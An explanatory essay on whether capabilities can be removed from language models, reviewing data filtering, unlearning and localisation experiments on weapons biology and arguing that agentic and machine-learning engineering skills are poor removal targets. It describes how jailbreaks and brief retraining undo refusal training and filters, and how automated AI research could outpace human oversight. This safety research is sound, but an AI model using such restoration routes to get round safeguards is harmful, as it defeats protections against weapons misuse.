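# Why agentic and machine learning engineering skills are poor targets for removal from AI models

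## What it means to remove a capability from a model

Removing a capability from a language model means leaving the model without knowledge or a skill that its training would otherwise give it. A language model is a program that predicts text, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Removal targets the weights, so if it succeeds, no rewording of a question can draw the ability out. Much of the research concerns dangerous facts, such as how to make a biological weapon. Developers also watch for two broader abilities that they consider dangerous: working alone for long stretches and doing research that improves AI systems. Whether developers could remove those abilities and still have a model that customers would pay for depends first on how a model acquires them.

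### How a model acquires its abilities

Models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for an open model of the same name, built at the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining is by far the largest stage. The model reads a vast collection of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3, and learns to predict each next token. Developers don't choose the resulting abilities one at a time. A model learns some chemistry by getting better at predicting chemistry papers, and some debugging by getting better at predicting forum threads about broken code. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes the strong claim that models gain capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" in pretraining, and that later training only brings them into a form people can use.

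Mid-training continues the same exercise on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, with some worked reasoning to prepare for later stages, followed by further training on long documents. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that frontier models now generally include a mid-training stage. According to the paper, this stage suits software agents because pretraining usually shows a model only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time and contains almost no records of agents at work. A whole software project can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and NVIDIA's mid-training used sequences of 256,000 tokens.

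In post-training, the last stage, the model first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then often learns from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and then goes through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. For agents, each attempt has many steps. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model calls a tool, reads what the environment returns, and receives a reward for the whole task or for steps along the way.

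Pretraining takes up most of the training time. On a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, the larger version of Olmo 3 needed about 47 days for everything up to the end of the long-document stage and about nine for post-training. But the results of post-training depend on the earlier stages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports giving the same standard course of agentic training to a model from the Qwen family and to an in-house model that had learned reasoning but had seen no tool-use data. The in-house model did much worse on most agentic benchmarks. The two models differed in other ways as well, but adding tool-use records to the in-house model's pretraining closed much of the gap. A developer who wanted to remove agentic skill would therefore have to consider more than one stage of training.

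### What turns a model into an agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and reading their results, and it needs ordinary software to do this. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent as a loop that combines a model with tools, memory and feedback from its surroundings, and calls the software that runs the loop the harness. Tools are outside programs such as a terminal, a browser or a search engine.

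Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives a small example. A user asks the model to fix the failing tests in a project. The model runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, finds and reads the source files involved, edits them, and runs the tests again. If something still fails, it repeats these steps. The result of each action is added to the text the model reads before choosing the next one. A larger job chains together dozens of such actions.

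Anyone can write a harness, and changing it does not change the model's weights. Removal would therefore have to target what the model contributes, which is agentic skill, the ability to plan, use tools, notice errors and finish long tasks. Machine learning engineering uses the same skills. The agent prepares data, starts a training run, finds that it crashed or scored poorly, works out why, and tries again. This work is the practical part of AI R&D, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable.

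### Three ways to remove a capability

Data filtering removes selected material from the training data before the model learns from it. Rathi and Radford tested this on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted a model that lacked medical knowledge but was still competent in biology, the closest subject. A classifier that needed little compute marked the medical content, down to single tokens. The training run then either skipped the marked tokens when it updated the weights or replaced them with a blank marker. Their largest models scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss elsewhere. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied filtering to weapons knowledge, and *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining.

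Unlearning tries to remove a capability that a model has already learned. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) survey the methods in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. In the simplest, Eldan and Russinovich targeted knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They compiled a dictionary that paired every name in the books with an anonymous substitute, then used it to make new training material so that generic text would displace the real details. Another method trains the model so that its internal activity moves towards fixed random noise when weapons knowledge comes up. It is doubtful that these methods delete much. According to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), existing unlearning methods suppress capabilities without removing them, and a few steps of further training bring them back.

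Localisation makes the unwanted knowledge gather in a known part of the network, which the developer then deletes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on simple stories in English and Spanish and aimed to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. Text labelled Spanish could change only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for text labelled English, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabelled text could change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

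Localisation takes more work than filtering, but it handles labelling mistakes better. If a filter misses a Spanish document, the model learns from it. Under localisation, a missed document still mostly changes the reserved weights, because those weights already handle Spanish, so removing them also removes most of what the model learned from the document. The method requires some extra computing. When Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model's learning of general knowledge slowed by 6%.

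### What does not count as removal

Omission is declining to train a model on a class of tasks. For example, a developer might leave hacking exercises out of reinforcement learning while leaving all the security manuals in the pretraining text. This removes nothing from the weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned from the manuals. Omission and filtering can look alike in mid-training, where developers assemble data for a purpose. One can distinguish them by checking whether material on the subject stayed in the earlier stages.

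Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that it could fulfil. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, cites research suggesting that this kind of post-training leaves the model's abilities in place and mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. People get past it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to avoid a refusal, or by training the model a little further.

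Developers also use separate classifiers to check the requests a model receives and the answers it gives, and to block the dangerous ones. These classifiers protect only while the developer runs the model on its own machines, because someone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

### Why anyone would want these skills gone

If a model lacks an ability, there is no risk that a safeguard around that ability will fail. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. They have human misuse in mind, but the argument is at least as attractive when the danger is the model's own behaviour, because it does not depend on the model having good aims or on a monitor catching the model in time.

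The worry about AI R&D is speed. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will produce more and better AI systems, which then do more research, in a loop that leaves people very little time to notice problems and react. Agents already do some of this work routinely. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train a model on their own. The agents prepared the data, ran the training (3.8 times per attempt on average), tested the results and submitted a finished model. The analysis found improvement over the starting model on all seven benchmarks, and carrying out a chosen strategy was no longer what limited the agents. In one attempt, Claude Code raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 0.10 to 0.65 within four hours.

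The worry about autonomy is supervision, because nobody reviews each of the many actions an agent takes over hours of work. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, stresses that agents act directly on the systems they connect to, whereas earlier models only generated content. It adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, so the people in charge may struggle to check that oversight.

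Both abilities appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists autonomous replication and automated AI R&D among the threats that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks cover. Listing a capability as a threat is not the same as proposing to remove it. Shah and colleagues call complete removal of a dangerous capability ideal, but say it has so far proved technically elusive and might damage beneficial uses too much to be practical.

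### Five tests of a good target

Some capabilities are better targets for removal than others. The five tests below organize the evidence and are based on difficulties that researchers keep running into. They don't come from any standard or company policy, and a capability can pass some and fail others.

1. The relevant training data can be identified. Filtering needs a label for each piece of text, and unlearning needs a sample of what the model should forget. Agentic skill gives a mixed picture here. Records of agents at work are easy to find, because developers largely generate them on purpose, and they made up a tenth of the mid-training blend that Singhal and colleagues used. About two thirds of that blend, however, was ordinary software-engineering material. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MidTool*, argue that the knowledge behind tool use lies scattered through manuals, documentation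 and code, most of which never shows an agent doing anything.

2. The ability can be separated from others. Barez and colleagues draw a distinction between knowledge, which is often fairly local, and capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge work together and so have no tidy location in the weights. Even knowledge has blurred edges. In their Wikipedia experiment Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that took out only biology articles with a stricter one that also took out medicine, chemistry and earth science, because biology turns up there too. The measure is how much else gets worse when the target goes.

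3. Few paying users need it. This one is commercial, and a capability could pass every technical test and still fail here. Almost nobody pays for a coding assistant in order to ask about pathogens. Plenty of people pay for one to fix failing tests.

4. What remains does not let the model rebuild it. A character's name in a novel is arbitrary, and no amount of reasoning will recover it. A method that follows from general principles is different. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned security exploits and reconstructs them by combining basic programming concepts. Here nobody has to attack the model or retrain it. Ordinary competence does the work.

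5. Restoration is expensive. Restoration means giving the model back what it lost, by further training or by supplying the information at the moment of use, for instance through a search tool. Shah and colleagues set the gold standard: restoring the capability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. Researchers usually measure this by training the model on the removed subject and counting the steps or tokens until the ability returns. By that measure, Bengio and colleagues report, the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods hold out for only several hundred steps. They rate careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out, while noting that nobody understands for which kinds of capability it works. The gold standard also has a catch, since it compares two costs and fixes neither. A skill that took nine days of post-training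 to create could meet it perfectly and be back in nine days.

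## Experiments that removed weapons knowledge

The most direct way to test whether a model can do without a subject is to train one version on all the data and another with that subject removed, then compare them. Few groups have published such a comparison, because training a model from scratch is expensive. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, said that the large AI companies could afford this work but reveal very little about their pretraining. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It didn't say how much it removed or what difference that made.

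### Training without the papers

*Deep Ignorance* answers both questions for a smaller model. EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and settings and differed only in what the team had removed from the training text. The filtering targeted biology that experts regard as a step towards weapons work. This material is not dangerous in itself, so the team could be fairly open about its methods and results.

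The filter had two stages. The first was a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific papers on the target subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier judged whether each remaining document was really about the target subject. A strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the shorter stage that followed. A weaker version used the classifier in the shorter stage, removed 5% of documents there, and replaced them with documents the classifier had cleared. Even the version that needed the most compute added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

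The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on the target subject. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set. The team therefore dropped questions that other models had answered from the options alone, which left 868. It also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the team compares the probability the model gives each answer. The general tests cover academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning, common sense and reading comprehension.

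| Filter | Target subject, options shown | Target subject, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when they were shown the answer options, but did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. Some of that lead may be test-taking skill, since it mostly disappears without the options, but the removal was less complete than the phrase "near chance" suggests.

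Filtering barely reduced general ability. The largest loss on MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, was 1.7 points with the strong filter and 0.1 with the weaker one. This is surprising because the filters were crude. Shilov and colleagues put the classifier's precision at 44% when it catches 98% of the target material, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. The EleutherAI researchers concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. They also concede that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

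The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on the 24,453 papers that the exam questions came from. This training ran for 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own internal activity when the subject comes up. It failed even when the further training used only ordinary encyclopedia text, which gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

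How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which a small company or a determined individual could afford, but they may not have 300 million tokens of well-chosen papers. The researchers claim resistance rather than robustness because they expect enough good data to bring the knowledge back, and they hope many attackers won't have it.

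The team also had a language model rewrite the papers with false biology and added the results to the training data, expecting the errors to crowd out anything the filter had missed. The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helped the models guess.

### Anthropic's filtering study

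*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison that Anthropic ran at about the same time, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The researchers scored every document for harmful content, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without the filter. Accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. It caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

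These numbers support the claim that removal can be clean, but they come from a model that had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. The study also did not test whether further training would restore what the filter had removed.

The study's most useful lesson is that the target is hard to describe. The team tried six kinds of classifier and compared all of them, except a simple search for dangerous names, on documents that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best. Running it over the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller classifier for that and tried Sonnet as a second check on what the small one had flagged. With the second check, filtering no longer lowered scores on weapons questions, which rose slightly, probably because real web pages differ too much from the artificial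 documents in the trial. The small classifier, which had learned from labelled examples, did better on its own.

### Filtering word by word

Dangerous material often appears in documents mostly about something else, and a filter that keeps or discards whole documents handles these badly. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French because English pages occasionally quote a French sentence, even though its developers had tried to train it only on English. In their own experiment on medicine, they compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

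They calculated how much training computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the token-filtered model, and about one thirtieth of that used for the document-filtered model. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. The ratio of 7,000 exaggerates the change in ability, because prediction improves slowly as computing increases, so a moderate gap in accuracy translates into an enormous gap in computing. Direct tests of medical knowledge are easier to interpret. Both kinds of filter lowered scores on medical licensing and entrance exams to around chance. When the models wrote free answers to patients' questions, the token-filtered model was correct at most a tenth as often as the ordinary model, while document filtering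 did less damage. Token filtering also slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology.

Medicine is a whole profession, a much larger target than weapons biology. Some of the exam questions describe a patient and ask for a judgement, so the filter removed more than a list of facts. This result is a problem for the claim that only small pockets of trivia can be removed. However, the models were small and were never good at medicine. The experiment shows that a small model won't develop medical competence without medical text, but it doesn't show whether a model that reasons well could work some of it out from biology and chemistry.

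The experiment also addresses an old objection to filtering, that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. Models pretrained without medical tokens declined them about twice as often as the ordinary model and still answered other questions normally, probably because unfamiliar text is easy to tell apart from familiar text. Models pretrained on data with whole documents filtered out did worse and also refused many harmless requests.

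Filtering still depends on accurate labels. When the researchers corrupted the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, but this somewhat reduces performance on everything else. Rathi and Radford also point out that the classifier finds tokens about a subject, while the developer wants to remove tokens that make the model better at it. The two overlap well for medicine but may not for some other abilities, because a passage may teach a model a great deal without containing any of the words the classifier detects.

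### Deleting the part that learned

Localisation is more robust to missing labels. In the bilingual experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model whose training data included 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish retained about as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model learns from one million tokens. A smaller share of the Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

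They tested how long the removal lasts by teaching biology again to their Wikipedia model, which had 254 million parameters. The model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with one that had never lost the subject. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and one that had been through unlearning needed only 13 million. Biology made up 3.7% of the original 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Restoring the knowledge therefore took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training had contained, which is close to the standard that restoring knowledge should take as much training as creating it. The retraining still took very little compute in absolute terms, because the model was so small.

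*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) took the approach further by giving the network a separate module, a small group of extra neurons, for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates the virology module, and updates the general weights less often or not at all. The main model had 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of general material and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as effectively as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the removal resisted further training about as well. The method performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run yields 16 models, and a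 vetted laboratory could receive a version that retains virology knowledge.

Two of the four subjects, cybersecurity and code, are closer to agentic skill than anything in the earlier experiments. The study therefore weakens any simple division between facts that developers can remove and skills that they can't, but doesn't eliminate it. The specialised code was in a niche programming language, and a model can lose that language and still program well in common ones. The researchers also measured how well the model predicted text on each subject, not whether it could complete tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used the method in any production model, and that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

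### Why facts suit removal

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* reviews experiments by other researchers in which removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The paper's hypothesis is that toxicity is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge, since a model can put together an insult from words it has seen in any context. A scientific finding is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that has read none of them is unlikely to state it correctly. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

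Weapons knowledge does well on the first of the five tests for a good target, that the relevant data can be identified. Specialists could supply about 24,000 papers as examples, and the vocabulary in them is so distinctive that a word list finds most similar documents. Another version of the *Deep Ignorance* filter, which flagged only documents its classifier scored as more likely than not to be relevant, removed less than 1% of pretraining documents. No comparable word list identifies the text from which a model learns to plan or to correct its mistakes.

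Biology can be removed from a model fairly cleanly, and the harm to other knowledge falls mostly on closely related subjects. In the Wikipedia experiment, a filter that removed only biology articles left the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, and a filter that also removed those subjects lowered its performance on them further. A developer has to decide how much related material to remove, and the model becomes less useful to people who work in those related fields.

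Few users of a general assistant need the removed knowledge, though none of the training experiments measured demand. A commercial case suggests who does. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic's Fable 5 model passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another Anthropic model, Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It also calls biology and medicine the area where AI could do the most good, so the loss is serious even if most customers never notice it. Anthropic can reverse the arrangement for approved users because Fable 5 still has the ability, whereas a filtered model would need more training first.

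Whether a model could rebuild the missing knowledge is the least settled of the five. Many details of biology are arbitrary, like names, and can't be derived from general principles, but others follow from things any biology student knows. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 45% on MMLU, far below a modern commercial model, and answered questions without reasoning at length. The filtered versions failed to fill the gaps, but this is weak evidence of what a much stronger reasoner would do. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, up to a point, and then less effective as they become able to learn from just the few examples that slip through. Their largest model was too small to show such a reversal, as was the 5-billion-parameter model of Roland and colleagues.

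Across the experiments, restoring the removed knowledge took a lot of further training, at least compared with unlearning. Supplying the information when the model is used is easier.

### Looking the facts up

*Deep Ignorance* tested its models on 1,000 new questions, written with the help of a language model from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the models had to answer from memory, and the filtered ones scored close to chance. In the open-book version, the prompt included the abstract, and *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models came close to the unfiltered one. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still understand a text that supplied them. The small remaining gap suggests that some background knowledge still helps.

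This was an idealised test, since the prompt always contained the right passage. A real agent has to find the passage, judge it and combine it with others. But agents with search tools do this routinely, and more capable agents do it better, so the facts in an agent's weights matter less as it improves, provided that someone has published them. Filtering therefore protects best against a model that works without tools.

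*Deep Ignorance* addresses this worry in a footnote. If a search engine can find the passage, a person can find it too, so a model that only reads it back adds little danger. This argument is fair for single facts, but it is weaker when the task is to find a hundred passages, notice which ones conflict and turn them into a plan, because few people can do that in an afternoon.

Circuit breaking partly closes the gap left by filtering. Models trained with it did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer, because the subject itself disrupted their processing. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection in the study. However, every defence failed when the researchers trained a protected model on the removed papers and then supplied the passages in the prompt.

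The same weakness could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own machines. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and give approved scientists access to a library of the papers left out of its training, an approach that works for facts because they fit in a prompt.

### Is filtering precise enough?

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company did not adopt filtering training data as its protection against chemical and biological weapons misuse. Removing only the most specific information had relatively small effects on the models' capabilities. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would have been much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected the problem to grow as models do their own research with tools instead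 of relying on memory. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen requests and answers, partly because it can update them when somebody finds a way around them.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence. Wei had not said how carefully Anthropic built its filters, whether it replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones from nearby subjects, or whether it tested the models on exam questions or on practical work. O'Brien considers replacement important because O'Brien found that extra general biology data makes up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge. O'Brien also questioned whether one model has to serve everybody. A developer could pretrain on filtered data, release that model to more than 99% of users, and continue training a copy on the removed material for registered biologists.

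Much of this disagreement arises because Wei and O'Brien were considering different situations. Wei was writing about models that stay on a company's own machines, where classifiers can monitor every exchange. O'Brien's research concerns open-weight models, which have no such monitoring, so the content of the weights is the last line of defence. O'Brien doesn't consider filtering sufficient even for these models, and worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies treat it as a robust solution, although attackers can retrain an open model or put the missing facts in its prompt. In the same post, O'Brien predicts that aggressive filtering will stop working as models become more capable.

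Whether a narrow filter makes a strong model much less dangerous is still in dispute. Wei reported from a company that builds strong models but gave no figures, while O'Brien has published figures only for far weaker models. The open-book test supports Wei on tools. On precision, the published experiments favour O'Brien for exam questions, but nobody has published a comparable experiment on practical laboratory planning with a frontier model. Wei added that the balance might be different for other dangers, and that papers on AI control, the study of how to supervise models that may be untrustworthy, might still be worth filtering. Like weapons papers, these are few and recognisable, and hardly any customer would miss them.

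### The part that nobody wrote down

All of these experiments treat weapons knowledge as something found in documents, but scholars of weapons programmes have long argued that much of it is not written down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drew on interviews with weapons designers and concluded that the work relies on tacit knowledge, the judgement that people acquire by practice and pass on in person. They suggested that if designers stopped practising and trained no successors, the ability to design nuclear weapons could partly disappear even if the documents survived. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes a related case for biology. State programmes with money, materials and written procedures still struggled because practical skill did not move easily between people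 or sites, and bad management made this worse.

Weapons capability may depend on practical skill as well as specific facts. If so, a filter that removes every relevant paper removes only the written part. A model that has only read about laboratory work lacks the practical part too. But a novice whose procedure has failed needs someone to look at the result, suggest what went wrong and propose the next attempt, and a model that could do this would supply some of what the novice is missing. This skill is close to the one an agent uses to fix a failing test in a software project, and it does not come from pathogen papers. WMDP-Bio doesn't measure it. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the benchmark's questions test factual knowledge, and that real biological risk may also depend on other abilities, including tool use.

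Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. The company's concern has moved toward long autonomous research, where it expects the most substantial biology risks to arise (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). A model doing such research could look up many of the facts that a filter had removed, and would still have the skills to finish the project.

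## Why long tasks and machine learning research are built from general skills

Filtering worked on weapons biology because much of the subject consists of facts that appear in few places. A developer could filter out machine learning's specialist literature in the same way, but the effect would depend on how much machine learning work relies on that literature. This is easiest to judge by breaking one job into its parts.

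### One machine learning job, step by step

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

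The job is AI R&D because faster training lets a developer run more experiments on the same hardware. An engineer or an agent would go through steps like these, most of them several times.

| Step | What it involves here | Where ordinary work needs it | Facts specific to machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Follow the script from loading data to saving the model | Any unfamiliar software project | What a training loop and a batch are |
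| Measure | Time each part to see where the hours go | A slow website or database report | How to read a graphics processor's activity record |
| Form a hypothesis | Suspect that the processor sits idle, waiting for data | Any performance problem | The usual causes of slow training |
| Edit | Make the script load the next batch in advance | Everyday programming | The names of some library settings |
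| Run | Start the script within limits on time and memory | Any long overnight job | How much memory a model of a given size needs |
| Read the logs | Spot a crash, a warning or an odd number | Keeping a server running | How the error normally falls during training |
| Debug | Trace the fault to its cause and fix it | Everyday programming | Typical faults, such as numbers too large for the chosen format |
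| Check the result | Confirm that the faster script still trains an equally good model | Testing after any change | How much two identical runs normally differ |
| Decide what to try next | Weigh the remaining ideas against the remaining time | Any project with a deadline | Which speed-ups tend to pay off |

Ordinary software and data jobs need every one of these steps. Someone who knew nothing in the last column would do badly at first, but most of its contents are short, public and well documented. Machine learning knowledge is also hard to separate from other knowledge. Programming graphics processors, for example, is useful outside AI laboratories. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a METR task that involves writing custom graphics-processor code for software that handles trade executions, which would take a human programmer about eight hours. A model that had lost the skill of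 programming graphics processors would fail at this finance task as well as at machine learning work.

### Deleting only the specialist facts

Even if a developer removed everything in the last column and nothing else, an agent with a browser could look most of it up. It could use a page of a software manual much as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used biology passages in the prompt.

An agent could often manage without a browser as well. The script's libraries are on the same computer, usually with their documentation, and error messages often identify the fault. The agent can also test a guess by changing a setting and timing the script again, which may take a minute. By contrast, a biologist who has forgotten a step in a procedure may need weeks and a laboratory to rediscover it. Machine learning knowledge is therefore a poor target for removal, because a model could often rebuild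 what it had lost.

Looking things up has limits because an agent must first notice that it lacks something. A model that had never read about numbers overflowing their format might accept a faulty result. Some useful knowledge also comes from experience, such as knowing which of ten plausible speed-ups is worth an afternoon's work. Removing the specialist facts would probably make a model slower and more error-prone at machine learning without making it incapable, though even a small increase in errors can matter a great deal on a long task.

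### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that a job has n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives the number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time, n = ln 0.5 / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula, n = ln s / ln p for any success rate s. The paper points out that once a model is right most of the time, a tiny gain in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the jobs it can finish, although people often cite compounding errors as a reason to expect long tasks to fail.

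A developer who wanted to limit autonomy could try to do the reverse and raise the model's error rate per step. The table shows the effect of raising it from 0.1% to 1%.

| | 0.1% errors per step | 1% errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step job | 99% | 90% |
| Success on a 100-step job | 90% | 37% |
| Success on a 1,000-step job | 37% | 0.004% |
| Longest job at 50% success | 693 steps | 69 steps |
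| Longest job at 80% success | 223 steps | 22 steps |

Slightly lowering a model's accuracy per step looks like a promising way to remove its ability to do long tasks. A loss of less than one percentage point would be hard to notice in a short conversation, but it would cut the length of the tasks the model can complete to a tenth. The developer wouldn't need to know where in the network agentic skill is stored, because any damage that made the model slightly more error-prone would be enough.

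But the formula applies equally to every subject. Success on a hundred-step task falls from 90% to 37% whether the task is a training run or a company's annual accounts. A general loss of reliability does shorten horizons, but it makes the product worse for everybody, including customers with short jobs, since failures on a ten-step job rise from one in a hundred to one in ten.

Making a model less reliable might even do less harm to AI research than to accountancy. If a model succeeds at a job 37% of the time, five independent attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success. Somebody then has to pick out the good attempt, which is easy when the goal is a faster script or a higher test score. Retrying also makes a thousand-step job feasible if it splits into ten stages with a reliable check after each one. If each stage succeeds 37% of the time, it takes 2.7 attempts on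 average, so the whole job uses 2.7 times as much computing as it would if every stage worked the first time. It is much harder to check automatically whether an agent was right about a disputed invoice, so an AI company with plenty of hardware could make up for the lost reliability more easily than an accounting firm could.

The formula better supports removing knowledge of a particular subject. Suppose ten steps of a hundred-step machine learning job depend on facts about machine learning, and removing those facts lowers the success rate on each of these steps from 99.9% to 90%. The job now succeeds 32% of the time, while a hundred-step accounting job still succeeds 90% of the time. Small gaps in knowledge compound over a long task, so a filter wouldn't have to be perfect to be useful.

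Removal only works if the agent doesn't recover the missing facts. If it takes three extra steps to look up each of the ten facts, and performs those steps as reliably as the others, the job becomes 130 steps at 99.9% each and succeeds 88% of the time. Removal would then have lowered the success rate by two percentage points. The drop would be much larger for an agent that couldn't look things up, or that didn't realise it needed to.

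### Errors that breed errors, and errors that get fixed

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely throughout the job, and that the model never recovers from one. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and their experiments show how real models depart from it.

In one study, each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model was given a word and had to find its number and add it to a running total. The task therefore required no outside knowledge or planning, only the ability to keep carrying out simple instructions. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15.

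Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to find out why. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more often the model erred at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, in which the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models handled the length of the record better, but they remained vulnerable to earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not vulnerable to them, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

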